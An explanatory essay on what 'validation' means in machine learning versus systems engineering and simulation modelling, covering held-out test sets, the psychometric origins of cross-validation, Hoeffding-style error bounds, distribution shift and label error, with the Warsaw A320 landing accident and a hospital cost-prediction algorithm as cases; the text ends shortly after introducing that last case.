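# Validation in machine learning and validation in systems engineering

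## The two meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, validation means measuring how well a trained model does on examples that its developers kept out of training. In systems engineering, validation means checking that a finished system does what its users need where they use it. People who build AI systems use the word in both senses, so "we validated the model" can mean either.

A model can pass one kind of validation and fail the other. For instance, it may predict the held-out examples almost perfectly but be useless because the examples record the wrong thing. Engineers use a separate word, verification, for checking a system against its specification, the explicit statement of what it must do. Whether a score on held-out examples counts as validation in the engineers' sense or is closer to verification depends on what people are comparing in each case.

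### Training, validation and test sets

Suppose a company wants a program that separates spam from ordinary email. It collects 10,000 old messages, and someone gives each one a label that records whether it was spam. The model is a formula that turns the text of a message into a probability that the message is spam. It has many adjustable values, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring the probabilities closer to the labels.

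Developers usually report closeness as accuracy or as loss. Accuracy is the share of messages on which the model gives the right answer. Loss measures how wrong each answer was, averaged over the messages, so lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.6 it is 0.51, and at 0.1, where the model was confidently wrong, it is 2.30. Accuracy counts both 0.9 and 0.6 as correct because they are above one half. Training generally works by reducing loss, because small changes in the parameters change the loss but usually leave accuracy the same.

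Accuracy can also overstate how well a model performs when one answer is rare. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, gives the example of 18 held-out patients, only one of whom has the condition. A model that gets 17 of them right scores 94.4%, but a model that answers "no" every time would score the same.

A model with enough parameters can do very well on its training examples by fitting coincidences in them. For example, if three of the spam messages came from people called Gerald, the model may learn to treat that name as a sign of spam. Statisticians call this overfitting. It lowers the loss on the training examples but doesn't help the model classify new messages, so developers test the model on messages they didn't use to fit it.

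Standard practice is to use two such sets. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual vocabulary to definitions that the statistician Brian Ripley wrote in 1996, though it notes that he was recording common practice more than inventing it. Ripley's training set is the examples "used for learning, that is, to fit the parameters of the classifier". The validation set is for tuning the classifier, for example choosing the number of hidden units (internal nodes) in a neural network. The test set is the examples "used only to assess the performance of a fully-specified classifier".

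In the spam example, the company might train on 8,000 messages and split the other 2,000 evenly into a validation set and a test set. It trains twenty versions of the model, with different sizes and settings, and keeps the one that scores best on the validation set. That score is probably a little too high, because the best of twenty versions is likely to have had some luck with those particular messages. The company therefore measures the chosen version again on the test set, which it has not yet used, and reports that score.

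The discipline is easy to break without noticing. Developers often watch the loss on some held-out examples during training and stop when it begins to rise. *Model validation in machine learning* points out that those examples are then development data, whatever the developers call them, because they helped to determine the final model. The guide also warns about the common last step of merging the training and validation sets and refitting the chosen model on both. Nobody has independently assessed the refitted model unless an untouched test set remains.

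The measurements on the validation set and the test set are both held-out validation in the broad sense. In each, developers compare the model's answers with labels from the same collection as the training examples.

### The word's origin in mental testing

The machine-learning sense of "validation" comes from psychology, where tests were used to predict how people would perform. For example, an employer might test applicants, hire some of them, and later check whether the high scorers had become good workers. Psychologists called a test valid to the extent that its scores correlated with an outside measure like this, called the criterion. According to *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019), much of the early work concerned how to combine several test scores into one composite for selecting employees or students.

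To build a weighted composite of scores, a psychologist fits the weights to a sample of people whose scores and criterion values are known, and can then compute how well the composite correlates with the criterion in that sample. Selmer Larson warned in 1931 that this correlation was likely to be "deceptively large", that it would shrink when someone applied the same weights to a second set of people, and that the shrinkage would probably grow with the number of variables. Larson split a sample at random to measure the effect. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) treats this as the first use of held-out data in the modern sense.

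Larson's data were educational, and in 1941 Paul Horst studied the prediction of success in marriage and found that his predictors did worse on a "check" sample than on the original one. So the held-out check did not begin with job performance. In personnel testing, however, omitting it could cost an employer money. In 1948 Albert Kurtz reported on a key for scoring the Rorschach inkblot test that was supposed to identify good sales managers in life insurance. The key was based on the records of managers whom their companies had already judged satisfactory or unsatisfactory. It sorted those same managers almost without error but was worthless when Kurtz tried it on a new group.

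Two years later Edward Cureton made the point with meaningless data in a short paper called "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney." He generated item scores for a group of students by throwing numbered tags on a table, kept the "items" that happened to go with good or bad grades, and obtained a test that correlated strongly with the same students' grades. Gelman (2009), in *A longstanding principle in statistics*, printed a letter from the psychologist Hal Pashler, who had found the same mistake in brain imaging half a century later. Researchers were selecting the spots in a brain scan that correlated with some trait and then reporting the correlation from the same scans. Pashler wrote that the problem was identical to Cureton's, with spots in place of test items.

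A little arithmetic shows how easily this happens. If a psychologist fits a regression with *p* predictors of pure noise to *n* people, the squared multiple correlation will come out on average at *p*/(*n* − 1). With ten useless predictors and thirty people that is 10/29, or 0.34, which corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.6. Plenty of tests have gone on sale with less. And Cureton's trick of keeping only the best items from a larger pool makes the inflation worse. Robert Wherry's response to Larson, also in 1931, was a correction formula that statisticians still use:

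adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *p* − 1)

For the thirty people and ten noise predictors, an R² of 10/29 adjusts to exactly zero, as it should. But such formulas depend on assumptions about how the data are distributed. De Rooij and colleagues quote a 1969 explanation that these assumptions were so often hard to satisfy that many investigators preferred to try the weights on a second sample.

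At a 1950 symposium, published the next year, Charles Mosier insisted that psychologists must determine the effectiveness of a composite "on a separate, independent sample", which the participants called cross-validation. To waste less data, he proposed dividing the sample in half, fitting weights on each half, and testing each set of weights on the other half. He used "cross-validation" only for testing on a second sample from the same population, and "validity generalization" for carrying a composite over to a different population, such as from the managers of one industry to those of another. Machine learning researchers still use Mosier's method and the word cross-validation, but they do not always keep his distinction.

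The vocabulary of samples was less settled. In his own contribution to the symposium, Cureton used "validation sample" for the people on whom the psychologist had *fitted* the weights, which is the opposite of the later usage. He also wrote that least-squares regression "over-fits", an early use of that word.

### From assessing a predictor to choosing one

The statistician Mervyn Stone gave the method its general form. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, described a "construction" subsample and a "validation" subsample, the second now being the part held out, and took the division to its extreme. Leave out one case, fit the predictor to the rest, predict the missing case and score the prediction. Do this for every case and take the average:

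C = (1/*n*) Σ L(*y*ᵢ, ŷ₋ᵢ)

Here *y*ᵢ is the true value for case *i*, ŷ₋ᵢ is the prediction made without using case *i*, and L is the loss.

Earlier researchers had used held-out data only to estimate how well a method would do. Around 1973 several people, Stone among them, realized that they could also use such data to *choose* a method, by computing the score C for each candidate and taking the one with the lowest. But once a score has been used to choose a method, it no longer gives a fair estimate of how well that method will do. To solve this, Stone proposed a "two-deep" analysis, in which one sets aside case *i*, chooses a candidate by running the whole leave-one-out comparison on the remaining cases, and only then uses case *i* to score the choice. The procedure is repeated for every *i*. Stone called the resulting expression for one of his simplest examples hopelessly complex and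 said that it would need a computer.

Ripley's approach does the same two jobs with less computation, using a validation set for choosing and a separate test set for assessing. Between 1951 and 1996, a "validation" sample was first the data for fitting, then the data for assessing, and finally the data for choosing. Medical papers still often use the term for the final test. In a footnote, Stone wrote that he preferred "assessment" because "validation" had "a ring of excessive confidence about it". Fifty years later, TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, also replaced the term, using "evaluation" instead.

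Cross-validation spread far beyond psychology. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) attributes this to the method needing only a fitting procedure and a loss function. With independent data, these are enough for an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. The method makes no reference to a purpose or a user. Stone remarked that a statistician might well choose a predictor with one loss function and assess it with another, but that the loss function for the assessment "should reasonably be considered fixed". Someone has to choose that loss function, and cross-validation cannot show whether they chose well.

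### How good was the criterion?

Psychologists already knew this as the criterion problem. Kurtz's managers were rated "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory" by their own companies. If the inkblot key had worked on the second group, it would have shown that inkblots could predict a company's opinion of its managers. That might be worth knowing, but it would show that inkblots could predict who manages well only if companies are good judges of that.

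A later and much more careful project shows the same gap. Carlson (1999) describes a study of 443 managers at Standard Oil of New Jersey, from first-line supervisors to executives. The researchers used Mosier's exchange of half-samples to build two scoring keys, one for a measure of success and one for "potential", the highest job level that an employee was likely to reach, as judged by the company's own career development committees. Cross-validation protected the second key against the error made with the inkblots, because the researchers tested it on managers whose data had not been used to build it. But it would not have revealed whether a committee mistook confidence for ability or favoured men who resembled its members. The more closely a key reproduced such a bias, the higher its cross-validated correlation would be.

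The objection was familiar in the field. In *Validity by Numbers vs. Validity by Theory* (1999), an extract reprinted from a 1961 article, Ebel borrowed Edward Thorndike's 1922 comparison of testers with a poor criterion to people who check their measurements of lightning's voltage against the loudness of the thunder. Thunder is related to lightning, but a tester who treats its loudness as the standard will judge a good voltmeter inaccurate whenever the two disagree.

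By the 1950s the profession had abandoned the simple definition. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) quotes the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who thought the correlation between a test and an outside criterion had become too coarse a definition of validity. An American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 found that it needed four types of validity, each established by a different kind of research. Two were based on correlation with a criterion, measured either later or at the same time as the test. A third concerned whether the test's questions fairly sampled the subject matter. The fourth, construct validity, was for cases in which no available criterion was good enough to serve as the standard. Researchers then had to ask whether the scores behaved as a theory of the underlying trait would predict.

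Machine learning adopted the held-out sample from this tradition but mostly dropped the argument about criteria. Its nearest equivalent of the criterion is the label. In the spam example, a low test loss shows that the model agrees with the labeller on messages like the old ones. If the labeller marked every newsletter as spam, a model that discards newsletters people have paid for will score well.

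### Verification and validation in engineering

The word has a different history in engineering. In the early 1970s the US Army sponsored what is usually considered the first large programme of independent verification and validation, for the software of its Safeguard anti-missile system. Teams outside the development group checked the developers' work. In a 1984 article, the software engineer Barry Boehm described verification as "building the product right" and validation as "building the right product", definitions that textbooks still repeat.

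Current standards define the two terms more formally. In ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the international standard for system life cycles, verification is confirmation by objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements, and validation is confirmation by objective evidence that it fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. In NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook*, verification tests check a system against its approved requirements, while validation tests check it against the concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system on a mission. Validation tests also call for realistic conditions and typical users. The two kinds of test may look much alike in the laboratory. Regulators have their own definitions, some with legal force.

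Engineers have also used the term inconsistently. An older IEEE glossary defined software validation as evaluating software to determine whether it "satisfies specified requirements", which Boehm would call verification. Some software engineers still use "internal validation" for checking a program against its written requirements, on the assumption that these capture what people wanted, and "external validation" for asking those people. A system can be wrong because its builders departed from the specification or because the specification itself was wrong, and only a check against something beyond the specification can find the second fault.

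### The A320 at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Two people died. The crew could not use much of the aircraft's braking equipment for the first part of the landing because its computers had not yet detected that it had landed.

An A320 slows down on a runway using wheel brakes, spoilers and thrust reversers. The spoilers are panels that rise from the wing and destroy its lift, so that the aircraft's weight presses on the wheels. The reversers turn part of the engines' thrust forwards. Reversers are extremely dangerous if they open in the air. In 1991 one opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 during its climb, and everyone on board died. Fully raised spoilers would also be dangerous in the air. Airbus therefore designed the A320's control logic to keep the reversers and ground spoilers shut until the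 aircraft was on the ground, and gave the pilots no way to override it.

No sensor directly measures whether the aircraft is on the ground, so the designers used signals from the landing gear. The spoilers would deploy if both main legs were carrying enough weight, or if the wheels were turning fast enough. The reversers required weight on both legs. In an ordinary landing, these conditions are met within moments of touchdown.

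At Warsaw the crew expected a crosswind with a risk of sudden shifts, so they came in faster than usual and with the right wing low, a normal technique for such a wind. But the wind had shifted behind them. The aircraft touched down late and on its right leg alone, and the left leg followed about nine seconds later. Water on the runway kept the wheels from spinning up. Neither condition held during those seconds, so the computers kept the spoilers and reversers shut. By the time they opened, there was too little runway left.

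The logic had worked as specified, so it would have passed a verification test that fed it these signals and checked its output against the written conditions. Validation would have tested whether the logic let a crew stop the aircraft in the weather they would actually meet. The logic failed to do this in a landing on one leg of the main gear on a flooded runway.

The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions in the face of the reported wind shear as the cause of the accident, and said the braking design had affected what the crew could do. A slower approach, or a decision to go round and try again, might have prevented it. Whether the design failed validation or verification also depends on which document is called the specification. The designers' higher-level requirement was presumably something like "allow the reversers on the ground and forbid them in the air". The logic failed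 verification against that requirement, because the aircraft was on the ground and the reversers stayed shut. An engineer can therefore turn a validation failure into a future verification test by writing down the missing requirement, but nobody can write down in advance all the requirements they haven't thought of. Weight on both legs was a proxy for being on the ground, as the committee's forecast at Standard Oil was a proxy for ability, and the designers learned from a crash when their proxy was wrong.

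### Validation of simulation models

People who build computer simulations use the word in a third way. The US Department of Defense distinguishes validation from verification, which establishes that a program accurately represents its developer's conceptual description, so that the code solves the equations it was meant to solve. Validation establishes the degree to which the model represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is a further step, in which officials decide that the model is acceptable for a particular purpose.

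An engineer might verify a program that predicts how far an airliner will roll after touchdown by comparing its output with cases that can be worked out by hand. To validate it, the engineer would compare its predictions with measured landings. If the predictions are accurate to within 50 metres on dry runways but off by 600 metres on flooded ones, the model is valid for planning dry-weather operations but not for deciding whether to land in a storm. All such models are approximations, so simulation modellers always judge validity by whether a model is close enough for a particular use.

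This third usage shares something with each of the others. The modeller compares predictions with data and computes an error, as a machine-learning developer does, but has to specify the model's intended use before interpreting that error, as a systems engineer would. The intended use also determines which data to collect. If it includes storms, the modeller needs measurements from storms, and a random sample of the landings already on file may not contain any.

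The two meanings conflict when an organisation used to validating simulations begins to buy machine learning. Thomas Keevers, an analyst at Australia's defence research agency, wrote the report *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* in response to people who argued that cross-validation, together with modern statistical learning, made traditional scientific practice irrelevant. He accepts that cross-validation, the standard check in machine learning, reduces the risk of overfitting and gives an unbiased estimate of predictive performance. But he argues that it rests on common but underappreciated assumptions and is unsuited to the complications of realistic problems. For example, if the developers of the runway model had trained it on dry landings and held out a tenth of them, the model would have scored excellently on that tenth, but the score would not have shown how well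 it worked for a pilot landing at Warsaw in the rain.

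## What a held-out score proves

Suppose the company with the spam filter now keeps a test set of 10,000 messages. The filter gets 300 of them wrong, so its measured error is 3%. The company wants to know how often the filter will be wrong on future mail. It can use statistics to answer part of that question precisely.

### The guarantee

Call the filter's error rate over the whole population from which the company drew its test messages the true error. If the company drew them independently and at random, each test message is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with a probability equal to the true error. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how far the average of many such tosses is likely to stray. For a fixed model and *n* independent held-out examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

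|measured error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

Here δ is how much risk of a misleading result the company will accept. With δ = 0.05 and *n* = 10,000, the logarithm of 40 is 3.69. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the true error lies between 1.6% and 4.4%.

The formula doesn't depend on the model, so a filter with a billion parameters gets the same guarantee as a list of forbidden words. Only the number of examples matters, and the company needs four times as many to halve the margin. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, warns that the true error is fixed but unknown, while the measured error is random. The 95% therefore describes how often test sets drawn this way would give a score within the margin.

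Hoeffding's margin is also wider than a good model needs, because it allows for the worst case, a model that is wrong half the time. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) compares it with bounds that use the variance of the losses, which is small when mistakes are rare. For the spam filter, the one-sided Hoeffding bound puts the true error below 4.2%, and the variance-based bound from the paper's experiments puts it below 3.4%.

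The guarantee holds only if the model is fixed before anyone draws the test data. A filter that memorised its training messages would make no mistakes on them, whatever its true error. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains why this doesn't contradict Hoeffding's inequality. For any given model, only a small share of the datasets one might draw would give a misleading score. But training fits the model to the dataset, so it may produce a model for which that dataset is misleading. Developers can avoid this problem by measuring the model on a second dataset drawn independently of the first. The inequality therefore gives a mathematical reason for the second sample that Larson and Mosier wanted.

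The examples must also be independent. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, warns about medical datasets that contain several scans of the same patient. Suppose 10,000 test scans come from 500 patients, and the model gets either all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong. Then the test contains only 500 independent observations, and the margin is 6.1 points instead of 1.4.

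Kästner also includes a short program that shows how easily information can leak from the test set into training. It generates 200 examples with 10,000 random features and random yes-or-no labels, keeps the 25 features that best match the labels, and only then sets some examples aside for testing. A model trained on the rest scores 76% on the test examples, though it can't really do better than 50%. This is the same mistake as Cureton's with the numbered tags.

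### Comparing a thousand models

Suppose the company measures 1,000 fixed filters on the same 10,000 messages and keeps the best. Each score might be misleading with a probability of up to 5%, so among a thousand scores some could easily be. To cover all of them, statisticians use the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If the company wants a total risk of 5%, it must allow each filter a risk of only 0.05/1,000. For *M* models the margin becomes

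√( ln(2*M*/δ) / 2*n* )

which is 2.3 points for the thousand filters. Because the number of models appears inside a logarithm, a thousand times as many models don't even double the margin.

The margin is wider because picking the filter with the lowest measured error favors lucky ones. Suppose all 1,000 filters have a true error of exactly 3% and make their mistakes independently of one another. Their measured errors will scatter around 3% with a standard deviation of 0.17 points, and the luckiest will probably score about 2.5%. Measuring the chosen filter on a separate test set removes the effect of this selection, because the filter is fixed before the test, and the margin returns to 1.4 points.

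Held-out examples cost money because someone has to label them. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) calculates that developers need 38,000 examples to measure ten models to within one point at 99% confidence. Giving each model a fresh test set would take 380,000. The 38,000 figure holds only if the developers don't use one model's score to design the next.

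If developers use held-out scores to decide what to build next, the union bound has to cover every model they might have built. Suppose they learn only whether each new filter beat the old one. After a thousand rounds, they could have built any of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ filters, and the margin of error on 10,000 held-out messages is 19 percentage points. This is a worst case, and developers rarely overfit the held-out set that badly in practice, but the theorem no longer guarantees much after that many rounds.

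### From the score to the need

The company's real concern is how often the filter will fail the people whose mail it sorts. Two more quantities separate that from the true error. The *error in use* is how often the filter would disagree with the company's labeller on the mail it actually receives. The *real failure rate* is how often it does the wrong thing for the users. Then

real failure rate − measured error = (true error − measured error) + (error in use − true error) + (real failure rate − error in use)

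The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation holds for any model. The bracketed terms are sampling error, the effect of distribution shift (a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in), and the difference between label and need. Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the sampling error. With a million test messages from the same source, the company could shrink that bound to 0.14 points, but the other two terms would not change.

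In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used a similar equation to explain why models do worse on a new test set than on an old one. Its terms were sampling error, a distribution gap, and an adaptivity gap, which arises when developers tune their models to the old test set. ImageNet is a set of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. The team built a new test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid labellers the original instructions.

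Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model that scored best on the original set went from 83% to 72%. Sampling error could account for about one point of the drop.

The newer models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than the older ones did. If years of tuning to the old images had inflated the scores, the newer models should have lost the most, because they had come out of more rounds of tuning. Each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the models kept almost the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest images from their pool.

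This result partly supports the use of held-out scores, since a developer who had used the old test set to choose between models would have chosen well. But the old scores differed from accuracy on the new set by about ten times the sampling margin, even though the new set's designers had taken care to match it to the old one.

A company that enters a new market can expect a larger shift. Suppose 200 of the spam filter's 10,000 test messages are in Portuguese, and it gets 104 of them wrong, or 52%. It gets 196 of the other 9,800 wrong, or 2%. Together those make the 300 mistakes and the 3% error. The company then starts selling its service in Brazil, and Portuguese messages rise from 2% of the mail to 20%. The error in use is now

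0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 52% = 12%

Nobody has changed the filter, and the 3% is still accurate for the old mix of mail.

The company could have foreseen this if it had scored the Portuguese messages separately, a practice that Kästner calls slicing. Two hundred messages give a margin of nearly 10 points, but an error between 42% and 62% would still have been worrying. Slicing would have worked only if someone had thought to divide the data by language and if the Brazilian mail resembled those 200 messages. If the test set had contained no Portuguese, no analysis of it would have revealed the problem. When the size of a shift is known, we can calculate the most it can raise the error. If one kind of mail replaces another in 18% of cases, the error can't rise by more than 18 points. But the company can learn that figure only by looking at the new mail.

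### When the label is wrong

The filter's output now differs from the labels on 12% of messages. As before, the labeller has marked every newsletter as spam, including those people pay for. Suppose that, for this and similar reasons, the labels conflict with the users' needs on 5% of messages.

When a yes-or-no label is wrong, the filter is right if it disagrees with the label and wrong if it agrees. Suppose the measured failure rate on the held-out test is 12%, and 5% of all the test labels are wrong. The real failure rate is 12% − 5% = 7% if the filter disagrees with every wrong label, and 12% + 5% = 17% if it agrees with every one, but the held-out score is the same in both cases.

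If the filter's disagreements were unrelated to the labeller's mistakes, the failure rate would be 15.8%. But the filter learned from this labeller and has probably learned to throw away newsletters too, so the real rate is likely nearer 17%.

Wrong labels can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong. A filter that always did what users needed would have a measured error of 5%, while a filter that matched every label would have a measured error of 0% and fail users 5% of the time. Anyone who chose by held-out score would pick the second filter, and a larger test set from the same labeller would only make them more confident in that choice. This has happened in practice, for example with a hospital algorithm whose developers used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness.

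Competition makes a held-out score less reliable. When many teams try to raise the same score, some may do it by exploiting quirks in the data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) summarises the critics' case against fixed test sets, which includes Goodhart's law, a warning against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measure.

Even with perfect labels, the loss may not reflect what people care about. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, simulates a detector for a condition that affects 1% of 1,000 cases. It makes between 112 and 135 mistakes in each run. A detector that always answers "no", like the model for the 18 patients, makes only ten. Camacho then counts a missed case as 100 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, the ten missed cases count as much as 1,000 false alarms, and the simulated detector scores better.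 Someone has to choose the weight of 100, because held-out data can't supply it. Camacho says that this information should come from experts in the application.

### The case for calling it verification

Before measuring anything, the company decided which messages would count, which answers would count as correct and how to add up the mistakes. If it also sets a maximum error rate, say 4%, it has a requirement it could put in a contract, that the filter disagree with these labels on no more than 4% of messages drawn from this population. The test then compares the filter with that requirement, without asking users anything.

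Testing a model on held-out data is what engineers call verification. It checks the model against a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that developers use to train and score the model in place of what people want from it. Like any verification, it can't detect a mistake in the specification, which here is the labeller's opinion of newsletters.

Software teams already write such requirements as code. *Quality Assurance Basics*, a chapter of Kästner's book, includes an automated test that loads a model, measures its accuracy on a labelled file and fails unless the accuracy is above 0.9, next to another test that fails if a search takes more than a second. Some safety engineers also describe model evaluation in terms of requirements. In Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson's guidance, *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, "Model Verification" is the stage that provides evidence that a model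 will still meet its requirements on inputs absent from the training data.

The fullest version of the idea comes from the car industry. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose that developers treat test data as a requirements specification. Kuwajima and his co-authors worked at DENSO, a Japanese maker of car parts, and their example is a model that tells pedestrians from vehicles. Its specification has two parts. One describes the environment:

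| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Fine weather | 40% | 30% |
| Rain | 20% | 10% |

The other sets the performance required in each of these conditions. On a fine day the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, because there are many pedestrians and they take priority. On a fine night it must recognise 85% of each. The developers and their client agree on all this at the start, before anyone collects test data to match.

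A specification like this would have caught the Brazilian problem if someone had written into it that 20% of the mail would be in Portuguese and set a maximum error for that mail. Writing such a specification isn't easy. Kuwajima and colleagues mention a catalogue of 1,469 known hazards for computer vision, and covering combinations of conditions quickly becomes impractical. They also point out that test data can't measure some properties, such as robustness against image changes that are too small for a person to notice but can change a model's answer.

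One criticism of ordinary practice is that developers divide whatever data they have into training and test sets. The two sets then resemble each other, but nobody knows how either relates to the data the model will receive in operation. On this account, an ordinary held-out score verifies a model against a specification that nobody wrote, though one might reasonably object that a specification has to be written to count as one.

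### The case for calling it validation

Kästner, who teaches software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that evaluating a model is "ultimately a validation question rather than a verification question."

In ordinary software, the specification for a function that takes a date and returns the next day's date determines the right answer for every input. A single wrong answer is a bug, even if the function is right 99% of the time. If the customer actually wanted the Hebrew calendar, the function still meets its specification, but the specification was wrong.

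Suppose a model decides whether a scan shows cancer. Nobody can write a specification that gives the right answer for every possible scan, which is why people use machine learning for the task, and nobody would reject the model over a single mistake. Kästner therefore recommends that developers ask whether a model fits its task, meaning whether its predictions are good enough to be useful despite the mistakes, instead of calling it "correct" or "buggy". He counts this question as validation because how good the predictions must be depends on what people need.

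Kästner compares training a model to writing requirements. A requirements engineer interviews users and turns their particular answers into a general description of what the software should do. Training also works out a general rule from particular cases. Kästner suggests that the learned model can be seen as the specification, which software then turns almost automatically into a running service. Verification would mean checking that the service computes what the model prescribes. Testing the model on new cases is more like taking the draft requirements back to the customers.

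His argument is stronger if we consider what happens when a model and a label disagree. A program that disagrees with its specification is wrong by definition, but a model can disagree with a label and be right. Suppose the model finds cancer in a scan labelled healthy, and a biopsy then finds a tumour. The hospital will correct the label and count the model's answer as right. It was already treating the label as a fallible report about the patient, and the held-out score as evidence of how well the model detects cancer.

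Kästner is right that a model has no specification like the date function's, but a requirement can also be about a rate. A manufacturer may promise that no more than one fuse in a thousand will be defective and test a sample from each batch. One bad fuse doesn't break that promise, and checking the promise is still verification. Kästner's test for an accuracy above 0.9 has the same form.

The biopsy also supports the opposing view. It came from outside the test set and showed that the label was wrong, so the held-out score had counted the model's correct answer as a mistake.

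Kästner's view is closer to that of Kuwajima and colleagues than the vocabulary suggests. He allows that examples "could be seen as partial or implicit specifications". He also doesn't think a good score is enough to release the cancer model. He wants a clinical trial of the whole system with the doctors who will use it, followed by monitoring. A held-out score is evidence about the patients' needs only if the labels record those needs and the scans resemble those the model will be used on, and the score itself can't establish either condition.

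### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Simulation modellers have argued about the same words for longer. *Model Calibration and Validation From A Statistical Inference Perspective* (Ting, Lymburn and colleagues, 2023) reviews the practice of road traffic modellers. Like other modellers, they understand validation as checking that a model is close enough to reality. But some of them judged their models on the data they had used for calibration (choosing the parameter values that best fit the observations), while others used new data.

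On that definition, comparing a model with new measurements from a real road may not be enough for validation. Ting and colleagues distinguish reality from the data generating process, which is reality together with the way people collect data about it. For instance, modellers rarely observe how many cars travel between two districts, so they estimate it from detectors along the roads. A model that predicts new estimates well has captured the traffic and the detectors together. If the detectors always miss motorcycles, testing the model on new data from the same detectors won't reveal the error. The same is true of a spam filter tested on new labels from a person who always mislabels certain emails.

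Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that no one can verify or validate a model of a natural system. The question mattered politically because American agencies were using such models to assess a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada.

Oreskes and colleagues used "verifying" a model to mean showing that it is true. That is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result. A groundwater model is open because it depends on rock porosity values that nobody has fully measured, averages over small details, and relies on assumptions about chemistry that may not hold at the site.

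If a model's predictions fail, the modellers may not be able to tell which assumption was wrong. If the predictions succeed, two errors may have cancelled out, or a quite different model may have predicted the same thing. It is a logical fallacy to conclude from a successful prediction that the model is true. "Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" gives the example of someone who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A friend who finds that person at home can't conclude that it is raining. Successful predictions can only confirm a model, which means making it more probable, and many varied successes confirm it more strongly than a few similar ones.

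Oreskes and colleagues also discuss a procedure familiar to machine-learning developers. Some hydrologists divided their observations in two, adjusted the model to fit one part, and compared its output with the other, which they called "verification". Oreskes and colleagues rejected the word and added that the model usually matched the second part poorly, so the modellers adjusted it again and the comparison became part of the calibration. A test set becomes a validation set in the same way when developers adjust a model in response to its test score. The article also cites a review of five studies that compared models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately.

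They suggest in passing that many artificial intelligence models have the same limits. Hoeffding's guarantee still holds here because the company has closed the system. It has stipulated the population, drawn from it at random, and counted the labels as correct whatever users think. Under those conditions, a theorem justifies the inference from 10,000 messages to the rest of the population. The system becomes open again when the company moves to Brazil or someone misses a newsletter. The point about rival models also applies to machine learning, where models with equal held-out scores can behave differently once conditions change.

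Oreskes and colleagues' argument has less force against engineering validation, because engineers claim only that a system suits a particular use, not that a model is true. They anticipated this reply. One group of scientists had proposed that a model need only be "adequate" for a given purpose, in that case compliance with federal regulations, and Oreskes and colleagues answered that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. Their answer is a fair warning about choosing the wrong purpose, but their own account of confirmation implies that evidence about a well-chosen purpose is still worth having.

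### What depends on the name

Some of this dispute is only about words. The spam filter's error is 3%, give or take 1.4 points, whether the company calls the measurement verification or validation. Developers who speak of a validation set are following their field's usage and have no reason to stop. The substantive question is whether the measurement can reveal a wrong requirement. A held-out score cannot do this if the test labels contain the same mistake, so in that respect it works as verification.

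The choice of word can still affect what people do. If the test set is a specification, somebody has to write it before development begins, and the client has to agree to it. At the spam company, the sales staff planning to enter Brazil might then have read that Portuguese would make up 2% of the mail, and objected. If the test set is a sample of old messages, they would have no reason to look at it.

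When the model disagrees with a label, a team that regards the labels as a specification will change the model, while a team that regards them as evidence will first check whether the label is right. It may discover, for example, that a spam filter was correct to let through a newsletter labeled as spam.

The most serious misunderstanding is about when to stop testing. A manager who hears that the filter has been "validated", and takes this in the engineers' sense, may see no need for a trial with users. Camacho's rules would reduce that risk while keeping the machine-learning meaning of the word. He wants the test set to match the way people will use the model. If the model is meant for laboratories in general, a different laboratory should produce the test samples. If it is meant to improve practice in one hospital, two groups of patients from that hospital may be enough. The company could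 test its spam filter by letting a few hundred customers use it for a week and counting the messages they move out of the spam folder.

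## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented a real model that matched its labels but failed its users, like the invented spam filter that threw away newsletters. American health systems used this commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It predicted its label, the cost of care, about equally well for Black and white patients, but it gave Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients.

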